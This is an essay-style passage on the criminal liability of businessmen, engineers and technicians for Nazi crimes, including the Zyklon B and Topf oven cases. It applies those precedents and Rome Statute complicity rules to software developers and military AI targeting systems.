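Zyklon B was widely and legitimately used as a pesticide long before the war. Its distributor, Degesch, sold large quantities to the SS, which used it to murder people in concentration camps, including Auschwitz. Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, and five of the eleven members of Degesch's executive board came from Farben's Vorstand. Prosecutors charged Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hörlein and Karl Wurster as members of the Degesch board.

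The tribunal acquitted the IG Farben executives on Degesch's board because the prosecution had not proved that they knew how the SS used Zyklon B. It reasoned that large deliveries to the camps had an innocent explanation, since Zyklon B was an insecticide and crowded quarters without proper sanitation needed a lot of it. The judges also found that the board had little influence on how Degesch was run.

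Its manager, a Dr Peters, testified that an SS man told him about the extermination programme in the summer of 1943, after swearing him to secrecy on pain of death. Peters said he was extremely careful to keep the secret. It was in his interest to say so, but the prosecution could not show that he had told any of the defendants. In 1946 a British court in Hamburg had convicted two men from another supplier of the same gas, on evidence that they knew about the killings.

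Prosecutors also accused three Farben managers of supplying drugs and vaccines for experiments in which SS doctors deliberately infected prisoners with typhus. Farben was eager to have a new typhus vaccine tested and accepted. There was again a real medical need, and the judges found that the company stopped sending drugs to the doctors once it suspected them of improper conduct. They applied the rule that when credible evidence supports both a guilty and an innocent explanation, a court must choose the innocent one.

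The judges asked what the managers knew, not what they should have found out. A director can be morally to blame for never asking why the SS wanted so much poison, but the managers were not charged with failing to ask. Because the poison was also an ordinary pesticide, the orders were a weaker warning than they seem now.

The judges were more willing to infer knowledge when they considered Flick's and Steinbrinck's donations to the SS. Both men belonged to a circle of businessmen around SS head Heinrich Himmler, which gave the organisation more than a million marks a year. Each arranged for 100,000 marks a year to come from a company he was connected with. An organiser had told the members that the money would pay for Himmler's cultural hobbies and for emergencies, and the prosecution could not prove that any of it had paid directly for a crime.

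The tribunal convicted both men. It could not believe that someone of Steinbrinck's intelligence knew nothing of the character of the SS. In its view, anyone who knowingly supported a criminal organisation with money and influence was at least an accessory to its crimes. It found no comparable threat behind the donations, and noted that some members had left the circle and were still alive.

These cases differ in how widely the facts were known. The judges thought the crimes of the SS must have been common knowledge by the later war years, whereas the use of one pesticide to kill people was a secret. The International Military Tribunal had also declared the SS a criminal organization, so the prosecution did not have to connect each donation with a particular killing.

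### Ambros and Dürrfeld at Auschwitz

The clearest evidence of initiative concerned Farben's plant at Monowitz, near the Auschwitz camp. At a meeting in Berlin on 6 February 1941, government officials told Farben to choose a site in Silesia for a new synthetic-rubber works. Otto Ambros, a chemistry professor on Farben's managing board, recommended Auschwitz. The evidence about his reasons conflicted, but the judges concluded that the camp was an important factor, though perhaps not the decisive one, and that Farben planned from the beginning to use the camp's prisoners.

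Walter Dürrfeld, the engineer in charge of construction, discussed the supply of prisoners with Himmler's chief of staff and left the details to be settled with the camp commandant. By October 1941 about 1,300 prisoners were working on the site. At a construction meeting in September 1942, which Ambros attended, Dürrfeld reported that labour was short and named further sources, including 1,000 Poles and 2,000 Russians. In July 1943 he and the commandant toured two coal mines that Farben controlled and agreed to replace British prisoners of war, who had put up considerable resistance, with camp inmates.

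Prisoners did heavy work without enough food or clothing. The SS took many of those who became too weak to Birkenau and killed them in the gas chambers. The tribunal found that Farben had no deliberate policy of cruelty and had taken some steps to relieve conditions. It still convicted Ambros and Dürrfeld because they had sought the workers while knowing of their suffering. It described the plant and the mines as wholly private projects in which the company had considerable freedom.

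Dürrfeld's case is the most relevant to people in technical jobs. He never sat on Farben's board, most of whose members were acquitted on this charge, but he received as long a sentence as Ambros. He ran the site, asked for the workers and could see what happened to them.

Being a subordinate helped some defendants but not others. After the invasion of France, Flick's group took over the Rombach steelworks from its French owners. For this, the judges convicted Flick but acquitted his salaried assistants Weiss, Burkart and Kaletsch, who had supplied information and advice while he made the decisions. The Farben judges convicted Hans Kugler, a sales director who was not on the board, of plunder for helping to carry out the forced takeover of the French dye industry, although he had not started it.

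### The dispute over the results

Lustig argues that German industrialists escaped responsibility for most of what they did, partly because of a disagreement about the nature of the Nazi state. Franz Neumann, a German labour lawyer who had fled to England and later joined American wartime intelligence, had described the state in his book *Behemoth* as a collection of competing authorities without central control. The prosecutors drew on this when they presented industry as an equal partner of the party and the army. The judges instead pictured an all-powerful state, like Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, with companies as its subordinates. Lustig criticises the judges for taking this picture for granted and paying little attention to how authority worked inside the state or the firms, though she does not recommend convicting people on Neumann's theory.

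This explains quite well the acquittals on aggressive war and Flick's partial success with the necessity defense. It explains the Auschwitz convictions less well, because there the judges did look at what the company was free to do and convicted the managers who had used that freedom.

Baars emphasises the Cold War. American and Soviet leaders had at first agreed that Germany had fought a war of economic imperialism in which industrialists played a key role. As relations between them broke down, American economic policy changed and the government no longer wanted to discipline German business. Baars argues that this change shaped the conduct and outcomes of the trials, the early releases, and the return of most of the convicted men to their former positions.

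Her argument is strongest on the releases, since McCloy could free people without any court reconsidering the evidence. It is weaker on the verdicts, because the main precedent on aggressive war dated from 1946, before policy had changed much, and the Krupp judges imposed the heaviest sentences in the summer of 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

The judges said they required proof against each individual. This is a good defence of the Zyklon B acquittals, because convicting directors for whatever their company sold would punish some who knew nothing. It is a weaker defence of the acquittals over forced labour, because Hebert also looked for individual knowledge and found that the defendants generally knew about the slave labour and tacitly approved of it. He and his colleagues disagreed mainly about how far fear of the regime excused the defendants.

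### Employees of firms today

An engineer at a surveillance firm could face some of the same questions. Neither private employment nor a junior position is a defence in itself. An engineer who adds a feature because the government credibly threatens prison has an argument like that of Flick's assistants. One who proposes a search by religion to the police without being asked is more like Weiss. Such proposals usually leave emails and budget requests behind, so initiative can be easier to prove than a state of mind.

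Initiative should not be treated as a requirement for guilt, however. Weiss's initiative mattered because it defeated his plea of necessity. An engineer who can refuse an order and lose nothing worse than a job usually has no such plea. Someone who only does what the customer asks can still be liable, as Kugler was.

The rulings on aggressive war would probably protect an engineer who builds a target-selection system that the government uses in an illegal war, but they would not protect one who knowingly helps with a particular war crime.

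The circumstances of the trials are much harder to repeat. Germany had surrendered, and the victors wrote the law, appointed the judges, and held the suspects and the files. The officials who ordered the Xinjiang platform remain in power, and their documents reach outsiders mainly through leaks. A prosecutor today might never see anything like the construction minutes that recorded what Dürrfeld said and who was present. Law No. 10 also covered people who took a "consenting part" in a crime, which is broader than the usual wording of aiding and abetting.

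Most of the convicted managers had used forced labourers in their own operations or taken over other people's factories, which is more direct than selling a product to the state. The tribunal convicted nobody on the Zyklon B charge, the one closest to a software supplier's position. Like Zyklon B, a software supplier's product has ordinary uses and does its harm when the customer uses it.

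## Suppliers and technicians on trial after 1945

A British military court had been less lenient with another seller of the same gas, the Hamburg firm Tesch and Stabenow. In March 1946 it sentenced the firm's owner and his deputy to death and acquitted the senior gassing technician. That month Soviet forces arrested four employees of Topf and Sons, an Erfurt company that had built the ovens for the Auschwitz crematoria. The men in both cases were closer to an engineer's position than Flick or Krupp were, because they sold, serviced or designed equipment that the SS used.

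### The evidence against Bruno Tesch

The firm Tesch and Stabenow had the sole right to sell Zyklon B east of the Elbe. It sent out technicians to fumigate buildings and taught soldiers and SS men to use the gas against lice. By 1942 Bruno Tesch owned the whole firm. He travelled for about 200 days a year, and Karl Weinbacher ran the business in his absence. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior technician.

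*The Zyklon B Case*, the war crimes commission's trial report in Legal Tools, states that the prosecution accused all three defendants of supplying gas used to exterminate Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". Guilt under this charge therefore depended on whether they knew how the gas would be used. An SS man and a prisoner who had worked as a doctor described the gassings at Auschwitz. The defence concentrated on what the accused had known.

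The main witness was Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper at the firm. He testified that in autumn 1942 he had found one of Tesch's travel reports in its files. According to Sehm, the report described a meeting at which army leaders told Tesch that they were shooting growing numbers of Jews and that burying the bodies was becoming unhygienic. They proposed killing with prussic acid, the poison in Zyklon B. Tesch suggested releasing it in a closed room, as was done to kill vermin, and agreed to train SS men. Sehm said he made a note of this and burnt it the next day on a friend's advice.

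The prosecution therefore depended on people's memories, which did not match well. One stenographer, Anna Uenzelmann, said Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings after he came back from Berlin, apparently as shocked as she was. Another, Erna Biagini, remembered reading only that the gas could kill people as well as vermin. Sehm's friend and the friend's wife partly supported his account, but they had discussed the events before testifying, which the court's legal adviser called "undoubtedly unfortunate". Tesch's lawyer asked why such a careful man would put a state secret in a file that the whole office could read.

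Still, all three employees connected Tesch with the killing of people in 1942. Tesch denied everything in *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch* but conceded that Sehm had no reason to wish him ill.

The firm's head bookkeeper also signed a table of its sales to the camps:

| Camp | Zyklon B in 1942 (kg) | Zyklon B in 1943 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Auschwitz | 7,478.6 | 12,174.9 |
| Sachsenhausen | 1,438.0 | 2,913.6 |
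| Lublin | none | 1,627.5 |
| Gross-Rosen | none | 429.5 |
| Neuengamme | 180.0 | 427.0 |
| Ravensbrück | none | 351.5 |

Auschwitz took about 82 per cent of these sales in 1942 and 68 per cent in 1943. Tesch swore that he knew nothing of the large deliveries and saw only the general monthly and yearly balances. Weinbacher's lawyer argued more convincingly that killing people took much less gas than killing insects, so the amount used for murder would not have stood out in the orders of a very large camp. If he was right, the figures gave the firm a reason to ask questions but did not prove that it knew the gas was used for murder.

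C. L. Stirling, the judge advocate who advised the three officers trying the case, thought the prosecution's strongest argument was that Tesch, being the kind of man he was, "must have known every little thing about his business".

### The dual-use defence

Tesch's lawyer also argued that his client should go free even if he had known that Zyklon B was being used to kill people. He said that supplying a material broke the laws of war only if the material was necessarily intended for killing, and Zyklon B had legitimate uses. The court gave no reasons for its verdict, but it could hardly have convicted Tesch if it had accepted this argument.

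International lawyers still disagree about whether Tesch would have been convicted under a stricter rule requiring help to be directed at the crime itself. *The Specific-Direction Requirement Would Not Have Acquitted the Zyklon-B Defendants* (Opinio Juris, 2013) argues that he would have been, but other lawyers replied that the court could not have convicted him under that rule.

A supplier can also escape conviction when nobody can prove that its product was used in the crime. A German court eventually acquitted Gerhard Peters, the Degesch manager who had learned of the killings from an SS man. The judge found no "conclusive proof" that the SS had used his deliveries for the killings, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted*. Tesch's lawyer had raised a similar doubt, but the prosecutor answered that Tesch's firm had a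 monopoly in the area.

### Weinbacher's knowledge and Drosihn's influence

The evidence against Weinbacher was weaker. No witness said he had read the travel report or heard about the gassings. Stirling told the officers there was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew, and that the prosecution relied on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". Weinbacher had full authority to sign for the company, and the prosecutor argued that anyone running it for 200 days a year had to read Tesch's reports. Weinbacher also earned a commission on profits. Stirling asked whether a man paid this way would keep watching the figures for one of the firm's less profitable activities, a question that could have helped Weinbacher.

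The officers convicted Weinbacher anyway, and the British hanged him and Tesch on 16 May 1946. They were the only businessmen executed in the western occupation zones for their part in Nazi crimes, according to a memorial exhibition panel, Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow*. Weinbacher may well have known, but the evidence shows little more than that he should have known, and the charge required actual knowledge. His lawyer pointed out that Sehm and Biagini were also employees and had not been charged, despite what they said they knew. Unlike Weinbacher, though, they could not accept or refuse a customer's order.

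Drosihn's defence said that he couldn't either. When Tesch and Weinbacher were both away, the head bookkeeper had power of attorney. Drosihn spent much of the year on the road, fumigating ships and checking delousing chambers, some of them in concentration camps, though he said he had never been to Auschwitz. He admitted seeing things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity and said he had told Tesch about them, but he denied knowing that the SS gassed people.

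Stirling asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. Stirling said that if Drosihn could not, he was not guilty, however much he knew. The court acquitted Drosihn, who later returned to the firm as a partner.

In 1998 the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, cited this direction in its Furundžija judgment and concluded that knowledge alone does not make someone an accomplice, because the help must also have a substantial effect on the crime. In a later civil suit, an American court relied on Drosihn's acquittal. Both courts inferred a good deal from a verdict given without reasons, and the officers may simply have believed Drosihn when he said he knew nothing. The ICTY itself warned that British military courts were less helpful as a guide to international law because they mostly applied British law.

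Stirling's question was also too narrow, because a technician with no say over sales can still help by training the people who use the product. The prosecutor said that Drosihn had taught SS men to use the gas. Drosihn denied it, but Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme states that he did give them courses. Lessons in delousing would make him an accomplice to murder only if he knew that his pupils would also use them to kill people. If he did know, it should not matter whether he had any say over sales.

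The ICTY discussed the American trial of members of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS killing squads. One defendant, Klingelhoefer, had worked as an interpreter, among other jobs. The judges said he would have been guilty even if interpreting had been his only job, because he located and handed over lists of Communist officials knowing that his unit would execute them. Software that flags people for arrest does something similar. The same judges cleared two low-ranking men of complicity because neither was in a position to change what his unit did.

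When pleading for a lighter sentence, Tesch's lawyer said that the SS would have achieved its aims without him. A local official who had organised deportations of Jews similarly argued that others would have taken his place, but a German court in the French zone rejected this argument. It held that a helper is just as guilty even if someone else could easily have given the same help.

### Prüfer, Sander and the camp ovens

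The engineers at Topf and Sons changed their product to suit the SS. The family firm made boilers, chimneys and incinerators, as well as ovens for civilian crematoria. German law required crematoria to burn one body at a time and keep the ashes separate. From 1939 the company supplied ovens that broke these rules, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons*. It also provided ventilation for the Auschwitz gas chambers.

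The SS accounted for just under two per cent of Topf & Söhne's turnover, according to *Kurt Prüfer*, a set of worksheets from Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne, the memorial at the former factory. *De ovenbouwers van de Holocaust*, by the criminologists Huisman and van Baar (2010), attributes the firm's involvement largely to a wish to limit losses and a "culture of perfection".

Kurt Prüfer designed all of Topf & Sons' camp ovens. In February 1941 he resigned, complaining that his monthly salary had fallen from 630 to 360 Reichsmarks and that he had a sick wife. In wartime an employee needed the firm's permission to leave. Its directors, the brothers Ludwig and Ernst Wolfgang Topf, refused it the next day because he was working on "urgent tasks", and then gave him a raise to keep him. The company's dealings with the SS depended entirely on Prüfer, according to Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Topf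 & Sons as Partners of the SS*, so the brothers could easily have ended them if he had left.

His letter was about pay and status, and he wrote it before the mass gassings at Auschwitz began, so it was not a refusal on principle. In December 1941 he asked for a bonus for new ovens, which he called pioneering and had designed mostly at home in his free time. The firm paid him 150 marks on Christmas Eve.

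Prüfer later proposed using waste heat from the ovens to warm a gas chamber, which would help the poison evaporate. On 6 March 1943 the SS construction office at Auschwitz accepted the plan "on the basis of your proposal" and referred to the room by its cover name, "Cellar 1".

Prüfer's superior, Fritz Sander, was a rival who thought he could design a better oven. On 14 September 1942 Sander wrote to the Topf brothers proposing a four-storey oven that would burn bodies continuously. He said it "must be regarded purely as a facility for extermination", and that reverence for the dead and emotions of any kind would have to be ignored. He wanted a patent before other firms thought of something similar. The company applied for one within weeks but never received it or built the oven. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum credits Prüfer with the application, but Sander's letter is better evidence that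 the idea was his.

Others besides the designers knew of the killings. Ludwig Topf, the works director Gustav Braun, and two other managers handled a telephone memo containing the word "gas cellar", according to Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company*. Heinrich Messing, a fitter, worked 35 hours of overtime in one week in March 1943 installing ventilation in a crematorium basement. In his work record he wrote "undressing cellar" for a room that the SS called a morgue.

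### Soviet confessions and company papers

In April 1945, after American troops had found the company's nameplates on the ovens at Buchenwald, Ludwig Topf met the works council to agree on what employees should say if questioned. They were to say that the business relationship was normal, that the ovens were standard, and that the firm had only obeyed orders and had prevented epidemics. Topf killed himself on 31 May, the day after the Americans arrested Prüfer, whom they released two weeks later.

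In March 1946 Soviet forces, who had taken over Erfurt from the Americans, arrested Prüfer, Sander, Braun and the ventilation engineer Karl Schultze. Under interrogation Prüfer admitted he had known since spring 1943 that the SS was killing innocent people in the gas chambers. He said he carried on because he had a contract and the Gestapo would have killed him if he refused. Sander said he had seen work on the new oven as his duty as a German engineer, much like building military aircraft. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Technology of Mass Murder* reprints both interrogations and adds that there is no evidence that any German was executed for refusing to take part in the murder of Jews.

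Sander died in custody within weeks. In 1948 the Soviets sentenced Prüfer, Braun and Schultze to 25 years each in a penal colony. Prüfer died there in 1952, and the other two went free in 1955.

These proceedings deserve little trust. Accounts disagree on whether there was even a trial. The Jerusalem Post's *Gruesome business* reports that the men confessed and were found guilty without a trial, while *When business helped a genocide* describes one in Moscow. Western scholars could not read the interrogation file until the Soviet Union collapsed.

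Some of Prüfer's answers were also wrong, mostly in his own favour. He admitted five visits to Auschwitz, while the memorial counts at least a dozen to Birkenau, the part of the camp with the large crematoria. The memorial also dates his knowledge of the gassings to spring 1942, a year earlier than he admitted. Interrogators inventing a confession would have had little reason to make him look less guilty.

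Surviving papers from both the company and the SS support the case against Prüfer and Sander even without the confessions. These papers include Sander's letter, the bonus request and the reply about the heating. Many of the company's papers reached the state archive in Weimar only after the death in 2003 of Jean-Claude Pressac, a French researcher who had obtained them from the firm. Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Preservation of Evidence* recounts that Pressac started out as a Holocaust denier, and that studying the SS construction files convinced him the mass murder had taken place.

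The papers do not justify giving all three men the same sentence. They show Prüfer proposing an improvement to a gas chamber and Schultze designing its ventilation. The memo suggests that Braun knew about the gas chambers but does not show what he contributed.

Ernst Wolfgang Topf had more power than any of them. He had helped keep Prüfer at the firm, and Sander had addressed the letter about extermination to him and one other person. But he had moved to western Germany, where a denazification case and an investigation for accessory to murder both came to nothing. He started another oven company and insisted until his death in 1979 that the SS had misused his products in ways nobody could have foreseen.

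### Technicians and designers compared

The Hamburg court acquitted a technician who apparently had no control over sales, while the Soviets punished salaried engineers, two of whom had designed equipment for the killing. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Prüfer would probably have been convicted even under Stirling's direction to the court. He had no formal control either, since Sander had to sign his letters to the SS, but he had great influence over whether the SS got the ovens because he was the only engineer at the firm who could design them. His heating proposal would also have weakened any plea of necessity, as Weiss's initiative did in the Flick trial.

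Sander's case is harder because nobody built his oven, so it was used in no killings. His letter is the clearest proof in either case of what an engineer was thinking, but under the ICTY's rule, a court could convict him only for other acts, such as approving the ovens that Prüfer designed.

The two approaches differ most over people like Messing, who installed equipment but neither designed it nor had any say in its sale. A court that asked Stirling's question would clear him, because he could not have stopped the delivery, but one that asked about the effect of his work might convict him, because he helped get a gas chamber running. The second approach is better, since people can contribute a great deal to a crime they have no power to prevent. Messing also had an unusually strong excuse. He was a Communist whom the Gestapo had imprisoned in 1933, and Topf had given him his first job after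 that. After the war he received a decoration for anti-fascism.

An engineer who installs a police surveillance system today may have no more say over the contract than Messing or Drosihn had. But Drosihn's acquittal is a weak defence for an engineer who gets the system working knowing that officers will use it to detain a minority.

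## Criminal complicity in international law, applied to developers

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), puts in writing many of the rules that later courts had to infer from verdicts like Drosihn's. It lists the modes of liability, the legally recognised ways of taking part in a crime, such as committing, ordering or aiding it. None of them mentions software, but Chatham House's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* (2026) describes international criminal law as technology-neutral, so a person can commit the same crime with a gun or a computer.

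### Helpers under the Rome Statute

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who aids, abets or otherwise assists a crime, including by "providing the means" for it. Under its purpose test, the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime but doesn't have to share all of the perpetrator's aims. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that someone who assists a genocide must mean to assist it, but need only be aware that the perpetrators intend to destroy a group.

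Article 25(3)(d) covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime, so a person can be guilty without wanting the crime to happen. In 2014 the ICC used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had first charged him as a principal perpetrator. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) stress in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed to the group's crimes, notably by providing weapons.

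Knowledge is a demanding standard. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person must be aware that a fact exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. According to Coco, the ICC has generally required a high degree of certainty. An engineer who thinks the police might abuse a system only suspects it, and the Statute does not expressly treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

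### The dispute over specific direction

The ICTY applied customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. It combined the knowledge test with the requirement from its Furundžija judgment that the help have a substantial effect on the crime. The helper did not need an agreement with the perpetrator and could be far from the crime in place and time.

For a short period the tribunal also required that a helper's assistance be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had supplied the Bosnian Serb army while it besieged Sarajevo and massacred men and boys at Srebrenica. A trial chamber sentenced him to 27 years in prison in 2011. The appeals chamber imposed the requirement when it acquitted him in February 2013, and held that a court must examine it explicitly when the helper is far from the scene. Perišić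 had supplied an army that was also fighting a war, and the judges found no proof that he had directed the supplies at its crimes.

This requirement would protect many sellers of dual-use technology. A database company that knew a police force was persecuting a minority could still argue, much as Tesch's lawyer did about Zyklon B, that its product also had lawful uses.

The specific direction requirement lasted less than a year. The Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected it in September 2013, when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for helping rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014 a different panel of ICTY appeals judges also rejected it in the Šainović case, which concerned Yugoslav officials and generals in Kosovo, holding that it had never been part of the customary law on aiding and abetting. Perišić's acquittal stood, but in 2015 the tribunal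 ordered a retrial of two Serbian security officials, partly because the trial judges had required specific direction.

The requirement was meant to protect officials who supply allied armies whose soldiers sometimes commit crimes. Few people think that every official who approves a fuel shipment is a war criminal, but the requirements of knowledge and substantial effect already exclude most such officials from liability. The fact that some of the ammunition went to ordinary battles is a weak reason to acquit someone who knew that their shipments were sustaining a massacre.

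### One engineer under four rules

Suppose a police force is detaining members of a religious minority without charge. It already uses a private firm's general records database. A police chief tells one of the firm's engineers that officers need to search the records by religion to find more people to detain. The engineer thinks the campaign is wrong but adds the search function for the usual salary. Officers then use it to find and detain 1,000 people, as part of a systematic attack on the minority that amounts to persecution.

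| Rule | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and substantial effect (Šainović) | Guilty | The engineer knew how the police would use the function, and it helped them find people |
| Specific direction (Perišić) | Probably guilty | The police wanted the function for this campaign |
| Purpose test, Article 25(3)(c) | Probably not guilty | The engineer acted for the salary |
| Knowing contribution to a group's crime, Article 25(3)(d) | Probably guilty | The engineer knew what the police leaders jointly intended |

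As with the locksmith, the purpose test and the knowledge test lead to opposite verdicts. A court applying the purpose test might still infer purpose from the fact that the engineer deliberately built a tool for finding the victims, but the engineer could plausibly have done it for the salary. A bonus for each person detained would be much stronger evidence of purpose, since the engineer would earn it only if the crimes took place.

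Article 25(3)(d) makes the purpose test less important when the customer is an organised state agency. A prosecutor could not rely on it if the search request came from one rogue officer, because there would be no group with a common purpose.

A colleague who knew about the campaign but only kept the general database running would probably be acquitted under the specific-direction rule. Under the knowledge test, the verdict would depend on how much the maintenance helped the police carry out the detentions.

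### Managers and superior orders

Superior responsibility, under Article 28, makes a commander or manager liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates over whom they had effective control. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known of the crimes. A civilian superior must have known of them or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and the crimes must concern activities within the superior's responsibility and control.

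An executive at a surveillance firm is almost always a civilian, so the stricter standard applies. The executive does not command the police who buy the product, but does control the firm's engineers. The ICTY accepted that a superior can be liable when subordinates aid someone else's crime. On that view, an executive who learns that engineers are knowingly helping with unlawful detentions, and lets them continue, could be liable for what they do.

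An order from the vice-president would do little to excuse the engineers. Under Article 33, an order excuses a person only if they were legally obliged to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are manifestly unlawful, so the defence is unavailable for persecution. For war crimes, it might sometimes help a soldier who operates a targeting system, but an engineer at a private firm would usually fail the first condition because an employee can resign. The separate defence of duress requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm, so the threat of losing a job is not enough.

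### Coco's four scenarios

Coco tests the existing rules on four invented cases. In the first, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and refugee shelters. If the corruption counts as an "attack", Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator who used the enemy's weapon as a tool.

In the second case, a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. The general could be guilty where the law accepts recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The ICTY accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, while the ICC's default standard is intent and knowledge.

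Only the third case involves an engineer. While working for an intelligence agency, the engineer writes an algorithm that promotes posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority, knowing that persecution will get worse. Riots follow. Coco considers this instigation, which means prompting others to commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the promoted posts influenced the attackers, and a person who had already firmly decided to attack cannot be instigated. The algorithm's design and the engineer's messages could provide evidence.

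In the last case, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses it to round them up. The officer recognised the potential for misuse but justified the system on national security grounds. Coco thinks liability for aiding and abetting would depend on whether the court applied the purpose test. Even under the knowledge test, the officer might not be convicted, because knowing that a system could be misused does not amount to knowing that it will be.

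All four people work for a state. Coco's closest example to a commercial developer is a supplier who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes. Such a supplier could fall under Article 25(3)(d).

### "Digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to go further. They focus on Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli military systems that proposed people and buildings to attack in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential militants and was wrong in up to ten per cent of cases. If that error rate applied to the whole list, up to 3,700 men would have been wrongly flagged. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and says its systems are tools for analysts.

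If officers approve names that quickly, the people who selected the training data and set the threshold for flagging someone make much of the decision. Scharf and Bazzy would therefore treat the AI system as a "digital subordinate" and its developers, procurement officers, operators and military officers as its commanders. These commanders would have to test the system before use, monitor it and step in when it went wrong. A developer could be liable for what a commander "should have known", and so could not escape liability by avoiding questions.

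This approach accounts for developers' influence, but it conflicts with current law. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software has no criminal intent. It also requires effective control, which a developer may lose once an army installs the system on its own computers. The "should have known" standard that Scharf and Bazzy rely on applies to military commanders and people who effectively act as such, whereas most developers would fall under the civilian standard. Scharf and Bazzy argue that judges could adapt the rules without a new treaty, but the Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and judges are likely to be just as cautious about who counts as a commander.

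Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and the humans behind them as accessories. They see the Katanga case as a model because the court did not need proof that Katanga wanted the crimes. But his group consisted of human fighters. As Coco points out, Article 25(3)(d) refers to a "group of persons", and a developer plus a program is not one. The provision also requires knowledge of the group's intention, whereas Scharf and Bazzy would sometimes include people who only should have known that their work enabled violations.

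They do reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of a guilty state of mind. They also criticise attempts to get a similar result from the broadest form of "joint criminal enterprise", an ICTY doctrine under which members of a criminal plan are liable for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. The ICC has not adopted that doctrine, and the UN-backed court in Cambodia found that it had no basis in the law of the 1970s.

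### Behaviour that nobody programmed

Machine-learning systems can behave in ways that no engineer wrote into the code. In the chapter *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo (2024) asks when harm from an autonomous weapon or a self-driving car counts as the programmer's own act. Bo considers programmers as perpetrators and leaves aside aiding and abetting.

In Bo's view, a programmer's responsibility depends on whether they could understand and foresee the risk, and whether preventing it was part of their job. A programmer who designs a faulty target-recognition algorithm might be responsible for the resulting deaths. The programmer usually would not be responsible if the algorithm was sound but an outside contractor mislabelled the training images, or if the enemy jammed the weapon's signals in an unforeseeable way.

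On this view, learned behaviour does not automatically excuse the developer. If tests show that a drone's software often mistakes farmers carrying tools for armed fighters, a programmer who reads the results and releases the software anyway could foresee the deaths. The programmer is harder to blame if the fault appears only after the army has retrained the software for six months on its own battlefield footage.

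Being able to foresee the harm does not make someone a war criminal. A programmer who negligently fails to test the software cannot be guilty of a war crime, although negligence can support a homicide charge over a self-driving car. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute. Bo argues that if it is not enough, programmers would escape responsibility in most of the war crimes cases that people expect. She is probably right about the consequences, but they are a better argument for amending the Statute than for reading recklessness into it.

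Complicity also depends on someone else's crime. If software labels farmers as fighters and an officer who honestly believes the label approves a strike on them, the officer has probably not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. An engineer who failed to notice the software's mistake would then have no crime to be complicit in.

An engineer who knew about the fault and hid it might still be liable as a perpetrator. Under Article 25(3)(a), a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent. The engineer must have intended civilians to die or known that they would. Coco also imagines an analyst who conceals a system's false alarms, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who orders the strike. All three could be co-perpetrators if they intentionally acted together.

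Opacity can also make it harder to convict people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes. Coco cites Anna Greipl's 2023 work on data-driven systems that their users cannot fully explain. Someone who trained a system to pick out a minority could claim that it had found the pattern in police records by itself. Evidence of what that person asked for, tested and approved would probably be more useful than inspecting the finished model. Coco considers intent relatively straightforward to prove when such evidence exists.

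### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

Many critics of autonomous weapons worry about an accountability gap, in which a machine kills civilians unlawfully and nobody is criminally responsible. In a 2023 article, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubted that this is a special problem. A normally reliable missile sometimes malfunctions, and a soldier may attack a civilian vehicle that he mistakes for an enemy tank. The law already treats such deaths as accidents. Heller thinks the gap for autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers, and he expects machines to make fewer mistakes.

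Bo argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that armies mostly use people and machines together, so nobody can neatly compare human mistakes with machine mistakes. A programmer's assumptions affect what the software flags, which in turn affects what an officer decides. Armed forces also publish too little about human error to provide a benchmark. Bo accepts that the accountability gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable, because the word "mistake" can hide failures in how an army selects targets.

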